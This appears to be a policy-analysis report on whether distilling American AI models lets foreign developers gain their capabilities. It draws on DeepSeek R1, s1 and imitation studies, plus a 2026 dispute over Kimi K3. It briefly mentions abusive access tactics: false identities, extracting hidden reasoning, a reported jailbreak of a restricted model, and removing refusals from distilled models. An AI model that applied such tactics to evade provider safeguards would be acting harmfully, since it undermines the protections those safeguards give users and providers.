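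- OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied that AI companies generally distil each other and, when pressed for a yes, said "Partly".
- A researcher at Zyphra, an American developer, writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that Zyphra also prefers distilling from models to paying people for data.

Developers also commonly distil from models they trained themselves, which breaks nobody's terms of service. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes how Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Ultra with more than ten specialised teachers of its own, and how Alibaba trained small Qwen3 models from a large one in roughly a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning.

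The accusers also face a charge of hypocrisy. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors, who alleged that it had downloaded books in bulk from pirate libraries to train its models. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that commentators raised the case as soon as Anthropic made its own accusation. The two complaints are quite similar, because both concern how a developer obtained text as well as what it did with it. Lambert thinks what was wrong in the Chinese case was almost entirely the methods, such as false identities and tricks for extracting hidden reasoning. He would call it "jailbreaking or abuse" and reserve "distillation" for the ordinary technique.

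Lambert's distinction is sensible for writing a law against the abuse, but it does not settle whether capabilities leak, because a student model learns the same thing from an answer whether or not its developer broke the terms of service. If distillation is as common and lawful as its defenders say, a government that wants to keep a capability within its borders has a harder problem, because it cannot rely on punishing offenders.

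### How much distillation explains

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert responded to Anthropic's February figures. He thought DeepSeek's exchanges were too few to matter and probably the work of a small team. He took Moonshot's and MiniMax's more seriously because he estimated that they contained many times the 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data his own institute used for its Olmo 3 models. He wrote that data on that scale could improve a model meaningfully, but he still would not call distillation a "crucial factor" in what these companies achieve after pre-training.

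His main reason is that in reinforcement learning the student model has to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing and can't be replaced by another model's text. The best models now need large-scale reinforcement learning, so more of their skill comes from computing that the developer has to do itself. The Zyphra researcher agrees that distilled text mostly gives a model its start, and that the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

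In *How distillation is used today*, from the summer of 2026, Lambert wrote that a typical fine-tuning set has about a million prompts with good answers, and that after training on one, a developer still has to generate and filter more data and then do extensive reinforcement learning. He also pointed out that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The teams behind two leading open collections of reasoning examples have struggled to improve their results by switching to stronger teachers, and sometimes a smaller model works better. If this also holds for large commercial models, blocking access to the best American model would hinder distillers less than one might expect.

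I think Lambert's argument is good evidence that distillation cannot replace most of the computing. It is weaker evidence about how much of the final skill depends on distillation, because CNAS describes a cycle in which a teacher's text makes later reinforcement learning more productive. Lambert also concedes that distillation helps more in some cases than others, and that quickly distilling a skill for which a developer has no training set up can bring "massive performance boosts". His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. This concession is important for restricted capabilities because a government would most want to restrict something new that foreign developers lack, which is where Lambert expects distillation to help most.

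He also has a stake in the outcome. The Olmo models are distilled from a mix of open and closed models, and he worries that a crackdown would cut American academics off from Chinese open weights.

The two people close to Chinese developers who spoke anonymously to Reuters gave a similar view. They listed engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes of Chinese progress, but did not say how much each contributed. Their claim conflicts only partly with the US official's view that distillation is the main reason for the narrowing gap, since a main reason can be one of several.

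China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reports two more arguments that China's commerce ministry made in July. The ministry said that Chinese models had come out around the same time as leading American ones, and that some led the world in certain fields. Neither argument rules out distillation. Developers can train a new Chinese model on the output of an American one released a few months earlier, and a distilled model sometimes outperforms the model it was distilled from. Lambert notes that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus. He believes this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into Sonnet so well.

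A better test is what Chinese developers would do without American text. CNAS points to China's lack of expert-written training data, but the Zyphra researcher replies that China has plenty of experts and could quickly build an industry to produce such data if it needed one. On this view, Chinese developers distil because it is cheaper and less trouble. Kevin Xu, an investor who writes about Chinese technology, argues in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* that ending distillation would be a temporary setback, which would affect independent laboratories most and the big technology companies least. This seems plausible, but a restriction may be meant only to delay developers. If distillation saves a developer a year, it shortens that delay by a year, even if the developer would have got there eventually.

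Xu has also suggested that America might benefit from letting some distillation continue, because developers "addicted" to it would never learn to take the lead. The Shanghai researchers who trained Qwen on o1's answers similarly warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. This view is hard to reconcile with the claim that distillation hardly matters. If Chinese developers depend on it so much that they don't learn other techniques, it must be contributing a lot.

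Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that a technique closes the gap between developers only if it helps those with little computing power much more than those with a lot. American laboratories also distil, often from stronger models that they have not released, so distillation need not favour the follower. It does favour the follower when the model being distilled is a rival's better one, because the leader has no better rival to learn from.

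### DeepSeek's account of R1

R1 is the one accused model whose makers have described its training in a peer-reviewed paper. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in Nature, say that the model's reasoning came from trial and error. They started with V3-Base, the pre-trained version of V3, and trained it into a model called R1-Zero without showing it any worked examples. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. A program scored each attempt on whether the answer was right and the layout was correct, and training favoured the attempts that scored above their group's average:

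$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and a positive $A_i$ makes the model more likely to write something similar again. The calculation uses no text from any other model. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

R1 itself took more steps. DeepSeek first fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand worked examples to make its reasoning readable, then alternated reinforcement learning with more fine-tuning. The origin of those examples is less clear. In a passage from its original description, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek said one source was "directly prompting models to generate detailed answers with reflection and verification", but did not name the models. The Stanford reviewers also found that DeepSeek had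 not fully disclosed the data it used to turn V3 into R1.

These examples cannot be the main source of R1's mathematical ability if the account of R1-Zero is accurate. After the first round of fine-tuning, the AIME score was 59.0%, well below R1-Zero's, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%. Fine-tuning data may have mattered more for practical programming. On Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, R1-Zero scored 12.2% and R1 scored 53.3%. The largest jump, from 25.6% to 44.8%, came when DeepSeek added a large amount of general text and software-engineering data to the fine-tuning. Outsiders don't know where all of that data came from.

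DeepSeek's denial is narrow enough to leave this open. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company told the paper's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. Huan Sun of Ohio State University found the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who refereed the paper, said he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method suggested DeepSeek had not needed OpenAI's examples. I find this persuasive for mathematics and similar tasks with checkable answers. It is also consistent with the agencies' list of DeepSeek's teacher models, which does not include o1. But this evidence does not cover DeepSeek's later models or the other accused companies.

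### What a model picks up from the web

In the supplementary material to the longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers write that they pre-trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not intentionally add text generated by OpenAI models in the final phase of pre-training. But they noticed that some web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which the base model may have learned indirectly.

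This matters because R1-Zero could learn how to solve a problem only if at least one of its 16 attempts succeeded. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^{16}$. That is about 93% when $p$ is 15.6%, V3-Base's starting accuracy on AIME, and under 2% when $p$ is 0.1%. So if answers from OpenAI's models had raised $p$ even slightly on hard problems, they could have made later training much more productive. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* raises the same possibility, that V3-Base guessed well partly because of its training data.

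DeepSeek tried to rule out the possibility that text from o1 explained the gains from reinforcement learning. It applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI launched o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. Reasoning can therefore improve without any text from o1. But Qwen2-Math-7B could still have been trained on answers from GPT-4, and 22.3% is far below R1's score.

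DeepSeek also reports that its early experiments with a general 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one produced no meaningful gains on AIME, while larger models improved a great deal. The company attributes the difference to size. But Qwen2-Math is equally small and did improve, so a base model's training data probably matters too.

Reading the web and copying a model are hard to separate even in principle. Suppose a fraction $\lambda$ of the text in a web crawl came from a teacher model. The pre-training loss is then

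$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{people}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{teacher}}\big[-\log p_\theta(y)\big].$$

The right-hand term is essentially the loss for distillation from text, so the student learns from the teacher in the same way whatever its developer intended. The practical difference is in how the text is selected. A distiller chooses prompts to draw out a particular skill and may obtain reasoning that the provider meant to hide, whereas a crawler collects whatever people happened to post. DeepSeek gives no figure for $\lambda$ and has not published its training data, so nobody outside the company can estimate $\lambda$ or check what was intentional. Some cases fall in between, because a developer who notices such pages and keeps them has made a choice.

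Passive uptake is in one way worse for export policy than unauthorised distillation, because the developer needs no account that the provider could close and may never have accepted the provider's terms. But people have to publish the model's answers first, so this kind of leak is likely to be slow and to come mostly from models with many users. A capability that only a few vetted customers can use would leave much less text on the web for a foreign model to learn from.

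## How much capability generated text carries

Much of the argument over how far Chinese models' capabilities derive from American models depends on how much a model improves when its developer fine-tunes it on a stronger model's answers. Outsiders cannot test this on the accused models because the training data isn't available to them. But several groups have published experiments in which they identify the teacher model, the training text and the student model, and DeepSeek itself published the largest.

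### One set of answers, seven base models

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models that it had trained to imitate R1. Four started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two from open-weight Llama models made by the American company Meta. DeepSeek trained all six using only supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning, so whatever they gained came from text.

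According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the text consisted of 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens each, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. (CNAS used Epoch AI's higher estimate of 6.4 billion.) More than three quarters of the examples were problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 attempt each of these problems several times and kept only the attempts that reached the right answer. The rest covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and many of them came from the data DeepSeek had used for V3.

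DeepSeek also fine-tuned its own V3-Base on these examples as a step towards R1, so seven models of very different sizes were trained on the same text. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on a single attempt. MATH-500, like AIME, tests competition mathematics, GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
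|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples:* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base (671B) | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
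| *For comparison:* | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and small differences mean little. The base model still clearly matters. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen comes within about ten points of R1 on AIME, and larger students score only a few points higher. Science scores rise more steeply with size, from 59.1% for the same Qwen to 71.2% for V3-Base. Factors other than size also matter, since that Qwen nearly matches a Llama five times as large in competition mathematics.

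The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o on AIME by 28.9% to 9.3%. But GPT-4o was well ahead on the science questions (49.9% to 33.8%) and on LiveCodeBench (32.9% to 16.9%). DeepSeek describes the small model as superior to the best closed-source models, which is true in mathematics but not in science. Since GPT-4o does not reason at length, much of the student's advantage probably comes from working through problems at length, which even a tiny model can learn to do from text, though it cannot learn a large model's knowledge of chemistry the same way.

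DeepSeek then checked whether the 32-billion-parameter Qwen could have done as well without a teacher. It trained the same base model by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of over five million attempts. The resulting model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. This was one recipe from early 2025, and a better one might have narrowed the gap. However, QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model of the same size from Alibaba, did little better at 50.0%.

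The result counts against Lambert's view that another model's text cannot replace reinforcement learning, but only for small student models. On AIME, V3-Base scored 77.9% after reinforcement learning alone, which produced R1-Zero, and 78.1% after fine-tuning on the 800,000 examples. R1-Zero scored higher than the fine-tuned model on the science questions (75.8% to 71.2%) and lower on LiveCodeBench (50.0% to 64.6%). So a developer with a base model as strong as DeepSeek's could reach the same level in mathematics by itself, using 101,000 hours of GPU time by DeepSeek's count. Distilled text in mathematics saves such a developer computing and time but does not supply a skill it could not otherwise gain.

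### What changed after 2023

Two years earlier, imitation had hardly worked in the best-known experiment on it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations that people had shared online. Crowd workers judged about 70% of the fine-tuned models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes worse.

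The student models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, LLaMA produced a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81%. GPT-4 judged 98% of the trained model's answers to have an authoritative tone. Gudibande and colleagues include one answer about a machine-learning method that has the same layout as ChatGPT's but is completely wrong.

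The researchers did better when they aimed at one narrow skill. On Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% before fine-tuning and 15% after fine-tuning on the conversations. When it was instead fine-tuned on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, it scored 27%, not far from ChatGPT's 31%. Those 6,000 pairs can hardly have contained most of the facts on the test. The model probably learned how to give short factual answers from what it already knew, which fits the researchers' view that fine-tuning mostly helps a model use knowledge from pre-training. They concluded that open-source developers should work on improving base models instead of imitating proprietary ones.

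By 2025 both the base models and the text had improved. DeepSeek's smallest student was the same size as GPT-2, the smallest model in the 2023 experiments, so the number of parameters does not explain the difference. But Alibaba had specialised that student's base model for mathematics. The text also contained much more to learn from, because an R1 example gives thousands of tokens of working, with false starts and corrections, whereas a ChatGPT conversation mostly gives conclusions. DeepSeek had filtered out most of the wrong answers, too. It used almost 30 times as many tokens as the 2023 experiments, although later results with tiny datasets suggest that the quantity mattered least.

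The conclusion of the 2023 paper "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" has therefore held up better than its title. Gudibande and colleagues wrote that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy another's behaviour, and Chinese developers now have strong base models. They also noted that imitators might get further by using the teacher model for reinforcement learning, which Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing.

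Facts still transfer poorly. In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) at Shanghai Jiao Tong trained Qwen2.5-72B on o1's mathematical answers and also tested it on other subjects. Its score on one test of general answer quality rose from 77.2 to 87.2, but its score on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, went from 10.6% to 10.4%, and on a Chinese test of factual accuracy it fell from 69.1% to 62.7%. Mathematical examples were unlikely to teach the model history or geography, but someone who judged it by its general answers could easily have thought that it knew more than before.

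The two studies also bear on OpenAI's warning that a copied model loses the original's safeguards. In the Shanghai study, the average safety score fell from 94.3% to 93.0%, and the score on one of the three tests fell from 92% to 86.5%. Gudibande and colleagues found that their student models became less toxic when trained on more of ChatGPT's text, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT does. Generated text can therefore transfer safety behavior as well as capabilities, unless the distiller removes the refusals.

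### How few examples are enough

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get strong reasoning from an existing model. They collected 59,029 problems, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solve them, and saved its reasoning traces. They then selected 1,000 of these, taking 384 from sources they trusted and the rest from problems that two Qwen models had failed to solve. They spread the whole set over 50 subjects and favoured long traces.

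Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The researchers then added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop, which made it continue and raised its score to 56.7%. Gemini itself scored 60.0%.

The choice of problems mattered. The student scored 36.7% after training on 1,000 random problems. With 1,000 chosen only for variety, it scored 26.7%, no better than before this training. Training on all 59,000 raised the score to 53.3%, one problem more than with the selected set, but took 394 hours of GPU time instead of 7. Correct answers mattered surprisingly little. The researchers graded only 53.6% of the solutions in the selected set as correct, so the student must have learned mostly from the way Gemini approached the problems.

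Muennighoff and colleagues also list other open models of the same size that learned from different teachers.

| Student (32 billion parameters) | Teacher, with its AIME score | Examples | Student's AIME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 0 | 26.7 |
| Sky-T1 | QwQ-32B-Preview, 50.0 | 17,000 | 43.3 |
| s1, without added "Wait" | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, 60.0 | 1,000 | 50.0 |
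| Bespoke-32B | R1, 79.8 | 17,000 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen | R1, 79.8 | about 800,000 | 72.6 |

Sky-T1 and Bespoke-32B used the same number of examples, but Bespoke-32B, which learned from R1, scored 20 points higher than Sky-T1, which learned from QwQ. The problems and training also differed, so the teacher may not account for the whole gap. Still, the result suggests a limit to Lambert's observation that stronger teachers often bring no improvement. The s1 team, a group of American researchers, seems to have reached a similar view about teachers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a later version of s1 replaced traces from Gemini, an American model, with traces from R1, a Chinese one.

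Returns from additional examples also diminish quickly. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen trained on 47 times as many R1 examples as Bespoke-32B did, but scored only 9.3 points higher, a difference of about three problems out of 30.

The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to how much skill has crossed a border. Lambert thought DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges with Claude were too few to matter, but 17,000 good examples can more than double the AIME score of a model with little training in long reasoning. A much larger number might add almost nothing to a model that has already been through extensive reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek's have. The effect depends on how much of the skill the student model lacked, which Anthropic cannot see from its logs.

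### Whether text adds a skill or brings it out

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their 1,000 examples taught Qwen very little. They think its pre-training already included a great deal of reasoning, and that fine-tuning only activated an existing ability. If this is generally true, restricting a teacher's text achieves little, because a foreign developer with a good base model could bring out the latent capability with a few examples from any competent teacher, including one with open weights. Restrictions achieve more if the text supplies something the base model lacks.

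*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, gives some support to the second possibility. They measured the range of problems a model can solve given many attempts, rather than its average score. After reinforcement learning, models used lines of reasoning that the base model could already produce, and the range of problems they could solve often narrowed as training continued. Six popular reinforcement learning methods gave similar results. But distillation introduced new patterns of reasoning from the teacher and widened the range.

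The mathematics of the two methods makes this finding plausible. R1-Zero could learn from a problem only if at least one of its 16 attempts succeeded. If the solution depends on a step to which the model gives a probability of one in a million, that step would appear in only about one in 60,000 groups of attempts.

Fine-tuning does not require the student to find the step itself, because the teacher's text already contains it. If $q_i$ is the student's probability for token $i$, $z_i$ its raw score, and $y$ the token that the teacher wrote, then

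$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_i}\big(-\log q_y\big) = \begin{cases} q_i - 1 & \text{if } i = y,\\ q_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Training therefore raises the score of the teacher's token in proportion to $1-q_y$, which is close to zero when the student would have written the token anyway and close to its maximum of one when the student would almost never have written it. Distillation has the strongest effect where the student differs most from its teacher, and reinforcement learning gets no signal there.

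The claim about reinforcement learning is disputed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model if the training presents problems in a planned order, called a curriculum. This is plausible too, since a model that has learned to solve easier problems is more likely to solve harder ones. If so, a developer could train new skills without a teacher model, using only more computing and a good supply of problems.

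The *s1* experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations of distillation. Muennighoff and colleagues found that the untrained Qwen could not match s1 even when they took the most common of Qwen's 64 answers to each problem. But a model may sometimes find the right answer even when a wrong answer is more common. A better test would check whether the untrained model ever solves the problems that the distilled model solves.

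Activation is a convincing explanation for competition mathematics, because the web is full of worked solutions and 1,000 examples can't contain much new mathematics. It is less convincing for the capabilities a government would want to restrict. If a skill is new and appears in little public text, a foreign base model has little to activate, and the teacher's answers have to supply most of the skill. Access to the teacher would then matter more than it did for s1, and the distiller would probably need many more examples.

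### What the text costs

Even the largest of these collections is cheap. Suppose that an exchange produces 5,000 tokens, close to the R1 average, and that a provider charges \$15 per million tokens of output, with the cost of the prompts left out. For R1's examples, that gives

$$800{,}000 \times 5{,}000 = 4\ \text{billion tokens}, \qquad 4{,}000\ \text{million} \times \$15\ \text{per million} = \$60{,}000.$$

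The same assumptions give these figures for other collections:

| Collection | Exchanges | Tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 examples of s1 | 1,000 | 5 million | \$75 |
| Bespoke-32B's examples | 17,000 | 85 million | \$1,275 |
| All the problems collected for s1 | 59,029 | 295 million | \$4,400 |
| R1's fine-tuning examples, rounded | 800,000 | 4 billion | \$60,000 |
| Alibaba's alleged exchanges with Claude | 28.8 million | 144 billion | \$2.2 million |

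The price of a thousand selected examples understates the cost of the data, because the s1 team needed the full pool to choose from. Even the full pool would have cost only a few thousand dollars.

DeepSeek says the whole of R1's training cost \$294,000 at a rental price of \$2 per GPU-hour, including \$202,000 for R1-Zero and \$10,000 for creating the fine-tuning data. A distiller who bought equivalent text for \$60,000 would save a couple of hundred thousand dollars, which is not much for a large company. DeepSeek's figure excludes the pre-training of V3-Base, but a distiller needs its own base model anyway. The figure also leaves out earlier experiments that failed, many of which a distiller can skip. The saving in computing is also likely to be larger for newer models, if Lambert is right that they need far more reinforcement learning.

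The 28.8 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba total 144 billion tokens on these assumptions. That is about 0.3% of a pre-training run of 45 trillion tokens, or about 1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. The length of an exchange is the weakest assumption. Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns implied 9,000 to 25,000 tokens each. At those lengths, the exchanges would total roughly 270 to 720 billion tokens, or 0.6% to 1.6% of the 45-trillion-token run, and would cost \$4 million to \$11 million.

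Alibaba could have gained a lot even though these percentages are small. R1's fine-tuning examples amount to 0.03% of the tokens in V3's pre-training data, yet fine-tuning on them raised V3-Base's AIME score from 15.6% to 78.1%. A developer can get most of a model's ability in one area from a tiny share of its training text if the rest has already given it a strong base.

### Whether a student can outdo its teacher

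Nearly all the students scored below their teachers, including the one in the Shanghai paper, whose subtitle refers to surpassing o1-preview, an early version of o1. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter mathematics version of Qwen on tens of thousands of examples, and it solved 13 of the 30 AIME problems to o1-preview's 12. But the caption to their results says that they had distilled o1-mini, a different OpenAI model, which solved 21. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) also objects that the student remained behind its actual teacher. Huang and colleagues themselves write that a distilled model is bounded by its teacher's capabilities.

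DeepSeek's V3-Base may be a real exception. It scored 78.1% on AIME after training on reasoning examples generated by an intermediate version of R1, which itself scored 74.0%. This is weak evidence, because the difference is only about one problem and the fine-tuning data also included material from other sources. But there is a good reason to expect such an effect.

DeepSeek discarded the teacher model's wrong answers, so the student learned from examples more reliable than the teacher itself. Suppose a teacher solves a certain problem 40% of the time. If the developer collects several attempts and keeps only the correct ones, every example the student sees for that problem is correct. The limit then depends less on how often the teacher solves a problem than on whether it ever does. R1, the teacher, solves 79.8% of AIME problems on the first attempt but 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts,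 which would leave the developer without a correct solution for only three problems. Filtering works only where a developer can check answers, as in mathematics and much of programming.

A distiller can also make up for a weaker student by having it generate more answers. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers, its 32-billion-parameter student scored 83.3%, above R1's 79.8% for a single answer. With the same kind of voting, though, R1 reached 86.7%, as did the 70-billion-parameter Llama student. Generating 64 answers to each question takes too much compute for most purposes.

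Reinforcement learning after distillation is a more lasting way for a student model to surpass its teacher. The student learns from its own successes, so the teacher's ability no longer limits it. DeepSeek did not use this step on its six smaller models, but wrote that it could improve them substantially. It cautioned that "advancing beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

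How much distillation undermines a restriction depends on the restriction's purpose. If it is meant to keep a dangerous skill out of other countries entirely, it fails even when the student model there is slightly worse than its teacher. But a restriction can still preserve a lead as long as followers depend on answers from models that the leader has already surpassed.

### Facts, tools and long tasks

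The evidence is strongest for short problems with checkable answers, but the campaigns that Anthropic describes mostly targeted tool use, software engineering and long tasks. The R1 experiments provide little evidence about those abilities. Almost all of DeepSeek's fine-tuning examples were a single question and answer, and R1 could not use tools such as search engines. DeepSeek also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because each attempt took so long to test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair, R1 scored 49.2% and V3 scored 42.0%, but on AIME they scored 79.8% and 39.2%.

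A student's small shortcomings also matter more in long tasks. A model that gets each step right with probability $q$ and cannot recover from mistakes completes an $n$-step task with probability $q^n$. A teacher with $q=0.99$ and a student with $q=0.98$ look almost the same on a single step, but over 100 steps the teacher succeeds 37% of the time and the student 13%. This calculation exaggerates the difference, because real systems can notice and correct mistakes, and a distiller can collect examples of the teacher doing so. Still, a student that nearly matches its teacher on a benchmark of short questions can be much less useful for a week-long programming task.

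On the other hand, CNAS describes a cycle in which a teacher's text makes reinforcement learning more productive. This effect should be stronger in long tasks, where each attempt can take hours and most may fail, than in competition mathematics, where DeepSeek's large base model did equally well without a teacher.

Anthropic's letter on Alibaba warned about hacking skills. A distiller can often check whether an attack on a test system worked, so it can discard failures and continue with reinforcement learning. But a complete attack takes many steps and requires detailed knowledge of software. A developer can get a method of working through problems for a few thousand dollars, but the knowledge has to come from a strong base model or from many examples on that subject. Alibaba already has a strong base model, so text from Claude could be more useful to it than to a developer starting with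 a weak one.

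## How much Kimi K3 owes to Claude Fable 5

In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Within a week the White House accused Moonshot of training the model on Claude Fable 5, which the US government had placed under export licensing a month earlier. This is the closest any public case has come to a restricted capability leaving a country through generated text. The published evidence makes it likely that K3 learned from Claude models of some kind. There is much less evidence that it learned from Fable 5, and very little about how much it gained.

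Many of the arguments depend on the order of events in 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both worldwide |
| about 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 16 July | Moonshot announces K3 |
| 22 July | Michael Kratsios accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 |
| 23 July | British and American government institutes publish a test of K3's hacking ability |
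| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |

### The June order

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the order as requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere in the world. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

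US export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. That rule is much harder to apply to a model that people reach through online accounts than to a blueprint in a locked office. Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

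The government was apparently concerned about hacking. According to RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026), Amazon had reportedly told the administration that Mythos 5 could be jailbroken, meaning its safeguards could be bypassed, in a way that threatened national security. This made the White House worry about China's access to the model.

The order could stop Anthropic's servers from producing new answers for foreigners, and for more than two weeks it stopped them for nearly everyone. It had no effect on answers that customers had saved between 9 and 12 June, and it no longer applied when Fable 5 returned. If Moonshot distilled Fable 5, it probably collected the answers either on those June dates or after the model returned. In both periods, the main barriers were Anthropic's terms and its refusal to serve China. The case is therefore a poor test of whether such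 an order works while it is in force.

### What the accusers have published

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an X post quoted by NDTV: "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable." He did not publish that information, but he said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, which let it switch quickly between ways of gaining access to them.

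In September the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the claim in their advisory, but their entry for Moonshot gives no number or dates for exchanges with Fable 5. Anthropic's count of 3.4 million exchanges for Moonshot dates from February, four months before Fable 5 came out.

Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US export controls restrict, and had used more of them in Thailand. If that is true, K3 may owe part of its strength to better hardware. Both accusations could be true, but any contribution from the chips would reduce the share of K3's strength that distillation could account for.

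The following day, several AI experts called the accusation "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, South China Morning Post). The copyright objection is relevant to Kratsios's use of the word "stealing", but not to whether Moonshot trained K3 on Fable 5's answers.

### Whether there was time

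Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July. "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS", he wrote sarcastically. But Fable 5 had also been available from 9 to 12 June, so Moonshot had up to 37 days between the first answer it could have obtained from Fable 5 and K3's announcement.

Three days is enough to collect a useful dataset. At the daily rate Anthropic alleges for Alibaba, a distiller would have collected 1.9 million exchanges before Anthropic withdrew the model. That is more than twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. Nobody has shown that Moonshot collected answers at close to this rate.

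Fine-tuning is also quick, even for a model of K3's size. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 50 billion of them for each token. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token. For 4 billion tokens, roughly the size of DeepSeek's set, this gives

$$6 \times (50\times10^{9}) \times (4\times10^{9}) = 1.2\times10^{21}\ \text{operations}.$$

A GPU that sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second would need about 830 hours, so a thousand of them would need less than an hour. Models built like K3 usually train less efficiently, but even at a tenth of that speed, a thousand GPUs would finish in a little over eight hours.

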